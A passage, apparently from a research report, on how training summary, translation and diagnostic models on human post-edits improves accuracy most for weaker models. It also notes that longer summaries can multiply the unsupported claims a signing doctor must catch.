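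Gemma also had the most room to improve, since its drafts were the least accurate of the three. In translation, too, training on post-edits helped far more in Russian, where the untrained model did badly, than in German, where it added two or three points. Physicians' edits likewise improved clinicians' diagnoses more than g-AMIE's, which were more accurate to begin with. Corrections probably help most when the model makes mistakes that the corrector can easily see and fix. All three summary models are small and far behind today's best, so a developer starting from a stronger one might gain less and still risk the same loss of accuracy.

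Longer summaries complicate even the good results. After training on filtered edits, Qwen's summaries averaged 220 words, up from 109. If the number of claims also doubled, a summary with 10 claims, one of them unsupported, would become one with 20 claims, two or three of them unsupported. The share of supported claims would barely change, but the doctor who signs the summary would have at least twice as many false or unverifiable statements to find.
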